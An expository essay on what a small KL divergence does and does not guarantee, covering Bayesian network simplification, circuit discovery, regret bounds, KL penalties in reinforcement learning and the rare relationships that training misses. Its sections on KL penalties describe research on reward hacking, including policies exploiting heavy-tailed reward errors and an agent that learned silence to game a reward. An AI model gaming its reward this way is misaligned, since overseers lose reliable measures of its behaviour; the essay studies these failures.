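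They traced the sharp fall to the arrows around the class variable, which the network has to predict. When a record has no missing values, as was the case throughout five of the six data sets, only the class variable's parents, its children and the children's other parents affect the prediction. Deleting an arrow elsewhere in the network cannot change the accuracy on such records, even if the arrow matters a great deal for some other question.

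The test also had little chance of detecting a loss of accuracy in a rare, high-stakes case. Ratnapinda and Druzdzel chose data sets in which no class was too dominant. The most likely class had a probability of 73% in one data set and between 11% and 52% in the others. They counted a prediction as correct if the most likely class was the true one, and they weighted all errors equally. By this measure, a model of the plant is right in 99.998% of hours with or without the warning light, because "no disaster" is always the better guess. Deleting the one link that the operator needs would therefore not change the model's average accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that weak links are often unnecessary for ordinary classification, but it does not show whether they are safe to delete when some errors are much worse than others.

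### Judging an arrow by one output

In *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal* (2010), Renooij suggested looking directly at the probability the user cares about. After deleting an arrow from A to B, we have to choose new probabilities for B that don't depend on A. Renooij derives a formula for the probability of interest as a function of the new probabilities chosen for B.

In her example all the variables are binary. A influences B and C, and both of these influence D. The user observes D and wants the probability of C, which is 0.58 in the full network. If x is the new probability of B, the network without the arrow gives

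(0.54 − 0.48x) / (0.86 − 0.68x)

Setting x to B's overall frequency, 0.72, minimizes the divergence over the whole network but lowers the probability of C from 0.58 to 0.52. Setting x to 0.49 would restore the original probability, but it nearly triples the divergence, from 0.06 to 0.17 nats. A user who acts when the probability of C exceeds 0.55 would make the right choice with x at 0.49 and the wrong one with x at 0.72.

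Taking the evidence into account is not enough to fix this. Given the same observation of D, the setting that minimizes the divergence over all the remaining variables is 0.73, which moves the output slightly further from 0.58. Specifying the output of interest does help, but the user then has to know in advance which outputs and observations matter, and must be able to calculate with the full network. Renooij had in mind networks still under construction, where experts tend to draw too many arrows and there is time to check each one.

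### Deleting connections inside a neural network

A neural network is also a graph, but its nodes are computations, not variables in the world. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the nodes can be attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and the layers that process that information at each position. An edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. To learn how a model does a task, researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that can reproduce the model's behaviour on that task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this search by deleting edges.

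The researcher supplies a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt that does not, and a threshold τ. For example, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the corrupted version the first year ends in 01, so the prompt gives no reason to avoid low numbers. ACDC then runs through a loop:

1. Start with the full graph at the model's output and work back towards the input.
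2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time. Delete an edge provisionally by replacing what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt.
3. Compute the forward KL divergence from the full model's next-word probabilities to those of the reduced model, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

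On the years task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also tried replacing KL divergence with task-specific scores, and concluded that KL was the least flawed option. On the years task, they measured how well ACDC separated the edges in the circuit found by hand from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC got 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the task-specific score.

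ACDC misses some components that matter. In a task where GPT-2 Small must work out which of two people receives a gift, some attention heads make the correct answer less likely. ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds because, although they are part of how the model works, they change its average output only slightly.

A mechanism that is seldom active faces a similar obstacle. Suppose an edge matters on a fraction f of the prompts, where deleting it raises the divergence by k, and has no effect on the others. It survives only if

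f × k ≥ τ

A model might answer "no" with probability 0.99 when a certain warning appears in the prompt, but "yes" with probability 0.99 if an edge is deleted. This reversal has a divergence of 4.5 nats. With τ at 0.01, the edge stays in the graph only if the warning appears in at least one prompt in 450. At 0.56, a threshold that Conmy and colleagues use to illustrate a circuit for another task, the warning would have to appear in at least one prompt in eight.

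Even that may not be enough, because ACDC deletes an edge by replacing its value with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the warning appears in both versions of the prompt, the two values may be the same. Deleting the edge then doesn't increase the KL divergence, so ACDC removes it however often the warning appears. To keep the mechanism, the researcher needs enough prompts that trigger it, paired with corrupted versions that do not.

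Kjærulff's method weights a rare context by its probability under the original network, while ACDC weights it by its share of the researcher's prompts. A researcher who suspects a rare mechanism can protect it by including more prompts that trigger it, but one who has never thought of it will probably include none. Unlike Kjærulff's limit, ACDC's threshold applies to each deletion separately, so many small losses can add up to a large one.

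### Circuits outside their prompts

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still reproduce the model's behaviour on prompts that differ from those used to find them. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on other variants of the same task. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

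The drop could be steep, as in a task that lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box recovered 93% of the full model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth box.

Rai and colleagues also mixed two tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. A circuit found on arithmetic alone failed on the boxes, and one found on the boxes alone did little better on arithmetic. The circuit from the mixture did well on both, scoring 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means matching the full model. So a mechanism can survive averaging when half the prompts use it, but Rai and colleagues caution that the circuit may recover it only partly if few prompts do.

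Most of these results bear on ACDC indirectly, because they come from EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the importance of every edge from gradients and averages the estimates over the prompts. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the two methods at equal circuit sizes on models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2 to 15%. But that accuracy covers only the chosen task, and the paper's version of ACDC measures divergence only on the prediction at the end of the prompt. Removing an edge that matters for some other behaviour can therefore leave both the accuracy and the divergence unchanged.

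Rai and colleagues reduce the averaging by clustering prompts according to which edges seem to matter for each, then looking for a circuit in every cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant, this put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. For subtler differences, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds a circuit for a single prompt, then tests whether the circuit alone can reproduce the model's answer and whether the rest of the model fails without it. Using a single prompt avoids averaging over prompts, which can hide a rare mechanism, but someone still has to find a prompt that triggers the mechanism.

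## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

KL divergence does not depend on the stakes of a decision, but a small enough divergence still limits how much anyone can lose by relying on the simplified model. This holds for every decision with finite stakes, including those the modeller never considered.

### A bound on regret

Let T be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. This is their total variation distance, and Pinsker's inequality relates it to KL divergence:

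T ≤ √( D(P||Q) / 2 )

Let S be the stakes, and let a policy be a rule that picks an action for each possible observation. Replacing P with Q changes the expected utility of any policy by at most S × T. Suppose policy a is best under P and policy b is best under Q. Going from Q back to P can lower the expected utility of b by at most ST and raise that of a by at most ST. Since b is at least as good as a under Q, it can be worse under P by at most 2ST. Pinsker's inequality then gives

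regret ≤ S √( 2 D(P||Q) )

For the walker with the umbrella, the stakes are 10 and the divergence is 0.205 nats, so the bound on regret is 6.4, while the true regret is 1. For the warning light, the stakes are 1,000,000 and the divergence is 0.00014 nats, so the bound is about 16,600, while the true regret is 19.

Most of the gap in the second case arises because Pinsker's inequality also has to hold for events with a probability near one half. Shifting such a probability by δ produces a divergence of only about 2δ² nats, while the same shift produces a far larger divergence when the event is rare. At the plant, the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.00004 on any event, but the inequality allows a difference of 0.0083. With the true value of T, the bound would be 80.

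No general bound on regret can shrink faster than the square root of the divergence, though. Suppose someone is indifferent between two actions at the current risk, and they ignore a small shift in that risk. As the shift gets smaller, their regret falls in proportion to it, while the divergence falls with its square. When the risk is near one half, the bound is only four times the regret.

To guarantee a regret of at most r, the divergence must therefore be no more than r²/2S²:

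| Stakes | Divergence that guarantees a regret of at most 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.0000005 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000000000005 nats |

Kjærulff's limit of 0.001 nats guarantees a regret of at most 4.5% of the stakes, which is 0.45 for the walker and 45,000 for the plant operator.

Total variation is the same in both directions, so reverse KL also gives a bound, and we can use the smaller one. In de Blanc's meteorite example, approximating the meteorite's probability by zero makes the forward KL infinite, but the reverse KL is only 10⁻¹⁸ nats, so the regret is at most about 1.4 billionths of the stakes.

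### Beliefs in a rare context

The bound limits regret averaged over everything the decision maker might observe. It is much weaker for someone who has already seen a rare observation. A context with probability q contributes q times its own divergence to the total D, so its own divergence can be as large as D/q. The bound on regret in that context is then S√(2D/q). Once q falls to 2D, this equals the full stakes S and guarantees nothing. With a divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound is therefore useless for any context rarer than one in 500. At the plant, an average regret of 19 per hour is a regret of 19,000 in each hour when the light is on.

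Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use a distance that does limit every conditional belief:

d(P, Q) = ln max P(x)/Q(x) − ln min P(x)/Q(x)

The maximum and minimum run over all outcomes x. The guarantee concerns odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. Replacing P with Q multiplies the odds of any event, given any evidence, by a factor between e⁻ᵈ and eᵈ. This follows because the odds are one sum of outcome probabilities divided by another. The two sums can change by different factors, but both factors lie between the smallest and largest ratios of Q to P, and the quotient of those two ratios is eᵈ. A belief of p therefore becomes at most

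p eᵈ / ( 1 + p(eᵈ − 1) )

and the lower limit has −d in place of d.

KL divergence cannot provide a bound like this. Suppose P and Q differ only in a context with probability q, where an event has probability 0.9 under P and 0.1 under Q. The KL divergence is 1.76q nats, which goes to zero as the context becomes rarer. The distance d stays at 4.39 because the odds in that context change by a factor of 81.

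Beliefs can also change considerably in ordinary networks. In a small fire alarm network discussed by Chan and Darwiche (2011), lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 is enough to raise the probability that someone tampered with the alarm from 0.50 to 0.65. That edit has a divergence of at most 0.0023 nats. When only one table changes and its variable is binary, d is the largest change in log odds within the table. Here d is 0.76, which limits the new belief to at most 0.68, close to the actual 0.65.

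However, a single outcome can determine d, even if that outcome is unimportant. Changing the probability of a meteorite strike from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹² gives a distance of 13.8, about three times the distance for a change from 0.9 to 0.1, although nobody would act differently. If an outcome has zero probability under one model but not the other, the distance is infinite. This is the case at the plant, because disasters never occur while the light is off. A small d is therefore a strong guarantee, but requiring one would rule out many harmless simplifications.

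### Rewards without an upper limit

The regret bound also requires finite stakes. This matters in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour so that it earns more reward. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Its predictions contain errors, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximize E[reward] − β D(π||π₀)

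Here π₀ is the base model, π is the adjusted model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope the penalty keeps π's outputs close to those for which the reward is reliable.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For any heavy-tailed distribution, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the first. Their construction has four steps:

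1. Choose a number c for the desired increase in the mean, and a threshold t much larger than c.
2. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities.
3. Scale down all other probabilities so that the total is still one.
4. Increase t.

The rewards above t now add at least t × c/t = c to the mean, however large t is. If F(t) is the original probability of a reward above t, the divergence is at most about

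(c/t) × ln( 1/F(t) )

For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this product goes to zero.

Take a reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Its mean is 1.5. With c = 100, the construction raises the mean to about 150:

| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 0.22 nats |
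| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 nats |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000045 nats |

If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same construction would have a divergence of about 100 nats at every large threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that for light-tailed distributions in general, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the possible increase in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

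They then treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the base model and no more utility than it has. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. In the last row of the table, the policy behaves differently in only one output in ten million, so someone sampling its outputs would almost certainly see nothing unusual. If the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected utility of the best policy grow without limit.

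In the heavy-tailed case, the policy fails to improve on the base model but need not be worse, because the small divergence still limits how far a light-tailed utility can fall. The theorem is more worrying when the harm itself is heavy-tailed, because applying it to losses instead of rewards implies that expected loss can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence is arbitrarily small.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, produce heavy-tailed rewards. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high reward. The best one was so improbable that using it 1%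 of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

This is fairly good evidence against the theorem's extreme case for those two models, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty is enough. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues add that errors and utility are probably not independent in practice, which could explain why true performance fell in earlier experiments as optimization continued. The theorem also doesn't predict that training will find these policies, since they are only one way to score well.

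### KL penalties on bounded rewards

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed construction, but a rare behaviour can still become common. The best policy under a KL penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is then their original ratio times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β.

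Suppose the base model shows some behaviour once in a million outputs, and the behaviour gets a reward 1 higher than everything else. If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best policy shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 99.8% of the time. The penalty for making a behaviour common is larger when the base model rarely shows it, but does not depend on how harmful the behaviour is.

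*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that when an automatic checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, the optimum given by the formula keeps the share of wrong answers among accepted ones the same as in the base model for each prompt, because right and wrong accepted answers become more likely by the same factor. Actual training can do worse than this optimum. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that updates which favour correct answers can favour accepted errors even more, because both depend on the same parameters. They prove that a KL penalty alone cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers, since neither the penalty nor the checker distinguishes between them. A small divergence does keep accepted errors rare if they were already rare in the base model.

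Adjusting the penalty weight β may not solve the problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a weight that would rank a truly good policy above both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the reward. It measured the KL divergence between the policies' state-visit frequencies in four simple grid environments, with ten training runs in each. In two environments, no such weight existed in any run. In the other two, the result depended on how the experiment turned the learned values into a policy.

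A large divergence does not prove harm either. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, and then found policies that performed well, though a KL penalty would have excluded them for being far from the base model.

### Small divergences over a long text

For a language model, the divergence over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to one nat over 10,000 tokens. If a decision depends on one typical token, the regret bound is 1.4% of the stakes. If the decision depends on the whole text, the bound reaches 100% at 5,000 tokens and guarantees nothing for texts that long or longer.

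The average can also hide where the divergence occurs. The average would be the same if the two models differed by one nat at a single token and agreed on the other 9,999. One nat is enough to separate a model that shows some behaviour in 9.5% of long texts from one that shows it in one text in a million. Under forward KL, the behaviour could be a warning that the original model sometimes gives and the simplified one almost never does. Under the penalty used in reinforcement learning, it could be a harmful behaviour that was extremely rare before training.

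In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested what an agent can do when its total KL divergence over a conversation is limited. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The base model, Mixtral, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference for the KL penalty. With a limit of 20 nats over a 256-token transcript, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Much of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

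Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower average divergence per token, but empty replies were just as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL divergence instead of the average per token. Another language model comparing transcripts chose the base model's over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

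With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always show a behaviour that the base model shows in only one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent in even that large a share of conversations. So the agent could be within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model imitates. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to the base model while the divergence between them is infinite. Total variation does satisfy it, so adding the two Pinsker bounds still limits the regret, but this helps only when both divergences are far below one nat.

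They also prove a result about an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and favours simple ones. After an unprecedented event, it still assigns some probability to the person starting to do something simple and strange. An agent can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a bound that does not grow with the length of its future. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviour can add little KL divergence, but it used Mixtral, which is not such an imitator, and the resulting behaviour was silence, which is not catastrophic.

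### Testing a decision against a given divergence

Pinsker's inequality does not use what the simplified model already predicts, such as that disasters are rare. A sharper method is to find the distribution under which the chosen action does worst, among all distributions R with D(R||Q) ≤ C. This set is called the KL ball of radius C around Q. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used such worst cases to choose robust actions in macroeconomic models. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2016) uses them to test whether a decision based on a statistical model would still be sound if the model had errors.

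If L(x) is the loss in outcome x, the worst distribution in the ball is

R(x) = Q(x) exp( λL(x) ) / Z

The worst-case distribution within a KL divergence of C comes from exponential tilting, which shifts probability toward outcomes with higher loss. The parameter λ sets the strength of the tilt and increases until the divergence reaches C. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with reward in place of loss. To compare two actions, Watson and Holmes let L be the loss from the chosen action minus the loss from the alternative. If the expected value of L is negative under the tilted distribution, the chosen action is better under every distribution within that divergence.

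We can apply this to the plant operator whose model has no link between the light and disaster, and who therefore always runs the plant. Dropping the link produces a divergence of 0.00014 nats. Always running is sure to remain better than shutting down every hour as long as the divergence is below 0.0029 nats, which is 21 times the actual value. But compared with shutting down only when the light is on, always running is sure to remain better only up to 0.0000029 nats. The actual divergence is far above that limit, so the test correctly leaves open the possibility that the operator is making a mistake.

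The test also gives a good estimate of how large the loss from the mistake could be. At a radius of 0.00014 nats, the worst distribution makes a disaster with the light on about 1,100 times as likely as the simplified model does. The regret under that distribution is about 22, compared with a true regret of 19 and a Pinsker bound of 16,600. The test detects the problem only because the modeller kept the light as a variable and considered a policy that responds to it.

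This test also fails when the loss is heavy-tailed under Q, because the sum that defines Z is then infinite for any λ above zero. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What’s in a ball?*, show that every KL ball around such a model, however small, contains distributions with an infinite expected loss, so the worst-case expected loss is infinite at every radius. Watson and Holmes avoid this by assuming that losses have a maximum, but Kruse and colleagues object that the choice of where to cut off a distribution is always somewhat arbitrary.

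Choosing the radius is easy when the original model is available, because one can measure its divergence from the simplified model. It is much harder when the original is the real world, and Watson and Holmes regard the general problem as open. They suggest trying radii up to the point where 1% of the outcomes sampled from the model carry 99% of the tilted probability. But tilting a sample only reweights the outcomes already in it. The simplified model of the plant produces a disaster with the light on once in 50 million hours, so a sample of a million hours would probably contain none, and the test would then reveal no problem.

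## What likelihood training leaves unlearned

Training data can miss a rare disaster just as a sample from a simplified model can. But a neural network can also fail to learn a relationship that appears in its data thousands of times. Training on log loss minimizes an average, and learning a relationship lowers that average by

(frequency of the context) × (log loss saved each time it occurs)

Suppose a context comes up in one example in 10,000. The true risk of a disaster there is 1%, but the model puts it at one in a million. Correcting the error would save

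0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

each time the context occurs, or about 0.000008 nats per example. Learning where some writers put a comma could easily be worth more. If it saved 0.01 nats on one example in a hundred, it would lower the average loss by 0.0001 nats. That is 12 times as much as correcting a risk that is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Each training step calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of examples, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It does not work out these savings in advance. In the rare context, the average push on the log odds of a disaster is the frequency of the context times the error in the probability, which here is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. A batch of a million examples would contain the context about 100 times and the disaster about once. How harmful the disaster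 would be does not enter the calculation. Whether the network ever corrects the error depends on how much data, capacity and training time it has.

### Too little data

At the plant, the warning light is on and a disaster happens in 0.00002 of all hours. The chance that a sample of N hours contains no such hour is

(1 − 0.00002)^N ≈ e^(−0.00002N)

A sample of 50,000 hours has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, and getting that chance down to 5% takes about 150,000 hours. A 50,000-hour sample without a disaster would still contain about 50 hours with the light on, all of them safe. The model that fits this sample best gives disasters a probability of zero, whether the light is on or off. Weighting each disaster a million times more heavily in the objective would lead to the same model, because the sample contains no disasters.

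Mutual information also determines how much data it takes to detect a dependency. With N examples, a model that includes the link has an average log-likelihood advantage of N × I(X;Y) nats over one that omits it. For the warning light, 50,000 hours give about 7 nats, nearly all from the one disaster expected in that time. The signal that separates a 1.0% risk from a 1.2% risk applies in every example, but the average advantage takes about 42,000 examples to reach the 1.9 nats needed for a conventional significance test.

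Counting occurrences can overstate the problem, because a network also learns about rare things from the text around them. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared language models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better, even when those words occurred equally often in both collections.

### Too little capacity

A network with unlimited data still has limited room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how features (properties of the input) compete for it. Their small network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild the original:

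h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The loss is

L = Σ vᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where vᵢ is an importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

In the simplest case, there are two features and h is a single number. The network can drop either feature, or it can store both with opposite signs, which works perfectly unless both are active at once. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Let each feature be active a fraction d of the time, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the importances be 1 and v. The average losses are then:

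| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | v(d/3 − d²/4) |
| Drop the first feature | d/3 − d²/4 |
| Store both | (1 + v)d²/6 |

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing both is best when d is below 0.16, and dropping the second is best above that. If the two are equally important, storing both is best until d reaches 0.57. Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions in a phase diagram, and the networks they trained switched between arrangements just as sharply.

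A rare feature therefore saves little loss, but it is also seldom active at the same time as another feature, so storing it causes little interference. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that the toy networks had unlimited data, so this result isolates the effect of capacity. The researchers who built the toy networks could also raise a feature's importance by hand. Ordinary training on log loss has no such setting, so a feature that predicts disasters gets no priority over one that predicts commas if both save the same log loss.

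Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a similar competition in language models. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded 30%. With the share held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero in small models and jumped above 60% in models above a certain size.

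They explain this as a knapsack problem, in which the network fills its limited capacity with whatever saves the most loss per bit. Spending one bit on a fact of frequency f saves f bits of average loss. Spending it on web text saves an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, a fact is worth storing only when its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to

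1 / M^(α+1)

The predicted exponent was 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. An exponent of 1.15 means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from an experiment in which Gu and colleagues removed training data. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only 56% of the biographies, without reducing the biographies' total share of the text, each one appeared more often and accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. A safety warning that appeared as rarely as one of these biographies, and took as many bits to store, would presumably be subject to the same threshold.

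Other work suggests that larger language models blur rare features instead of dropping them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap between tokens shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. In toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison, rarer features overlapped more. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements on language models cover only the final layer, which turns internal values into token predictions. A model could represent both "light" and "disaster" clearly and still lack the link between them.

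### Too little training

When data and capacity are sufficient, the order of learning still matters, because training stops at some point. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network learns separate skills, each either present or absent, and that the most frequently used come first. The frequency of the kth skill follows a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

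If every skill saves the same loss when it applies, the loss that remains after learning n skills, beyond the unavoidable part, is proportional to n^(−α). The model gives a separate formula for each limit:

| Limit | Number of skills learned | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| N parameters | N/C | Each skill takes up C parameters |
| D examples | proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) | Each skill needs τ examples |
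| S training steps | (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) | The first skill takes T steps, and learning time is inversely proportional to frequency |

They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies varied widely. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on a subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss across all subtasks fell smoothly.

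For the Pythia language models, they measured α at about 0.083. According to the formulas, a model with ten times the parameters would learn ten times as many skills, the rarest of them about 12 times rarer than before, but its remaining loss would be only 17% lower. A small change in average loss can therefore reflect many rare skills gained or lost. But language models fit the theory only loosely. On most tokens, the loss improved gradually over several model sizes, and Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the assumed learning times usually make the loss fall more slowly with training than it does in published results.

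*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real text. It tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. A typical token's loss stayed level, fell over a short period and levelled off again. The fall came at nearly the same point in runs with different random starting values, and rarer tokens tended to be learned later. The distribution of these learning times was enough to reproduce the shape of the overall loss curve. Some tokens were still unlearned when training ended.

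Wang and colleagues then gave more weight to samples with many tokens that the model was about to learn, which made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster. This is a sensible way to reduce average loss quickly, but it favours whatever is easiest to learn next, whether or not anything important depends on it.

A model's representations of rare words may show signs of having had little training. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examined the list of numbers that represents each word. These numbers settled early for the most frequent words, but for many rarer words they still correlated with their random starting values at the end of training.

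Until a network learns a relationship, it may rely on a shortcut. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied models that had to choose between two entities. Early in training, the models favoured the entity they had seen more often, and later they learned the correct method. But when the density of relevant data was only 0.01%, they never learned it and relied instead on the entities' positions in the question.

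### How much of the tail scale recovers

Larger models learn more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for academic references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 answers. References were more accurate when the model had more parameters and when the topic had more papers. The larger version of Llama 3.1 also cited more obscure work. The real papers it cited had a median of 806 citations for the version with 405 billion parameters, compared with 2,419 for the version with 8 billion. According to their fitted curve, a model needs about twice as many parameters to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many papers.

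The gap between common and rare topics was still large at the largest model sizes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million papers, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their estimate extrapolates well beyond the data from a curve that explains 60% of the variation, and they could not vary a topic's frequency independently of everything else.

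Li (2026) reached a similar result in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, using 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The best models answered 22 to 28% of the most obscure questions correctly, partly by lucky guesses. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. Li argues that better methods can compress a skill, but models have to store arbitrary facts because they cannot derive them.

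Scale will therefore arguably shrink the problem without any change to the objective, and the evidence supports this for relationships that appear often enough in the data. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that scaling has improved average performance while failures on infrequent knowledge persist. Some of those failures will presumably disappear as models grow.

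The argument is much weaker for relationships that are rarer than the data can show. More parameters cannot help a model learn a link from a sample that contains no trace of it. An event that occurs once in n cases on average has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of n independent cases, so ten times as much data makes the frequency with that chance of absence ten times lower. Suppose there were a warning like the one at the plant at every power of ten in frequency, from one in a hundred thousand to one in a trillion, and each tenfold drop in frequency made the disaster ten times as harmful. Every warning would then be worth about the same on average. Each tenfold increase in data would remove about the same amount of regret, while the improvement in log loss would get smaller each time.

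However, how well a language model learns about a danger depends on how often text describes it, and people write about meteorite strikes far more often than they suffer them. A single maintenance manual could also explain what the warning light means, and a capable model might work it out from what it knows about similar plants. Smith and colleagues recommend letting models look up documents on very rare topics so that they don't have to store the information. Scale is least likely to recover relationships that nobody has written down and that do not follow from anything more common.

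### Training on a model's own output

A relationship that one model learns can still disappear if later models train on its output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls this process model collapse. The models first lose information about improbable events, the tails of the distribution. They later converge on a distribution that has little in common with the original and usually much less variety.

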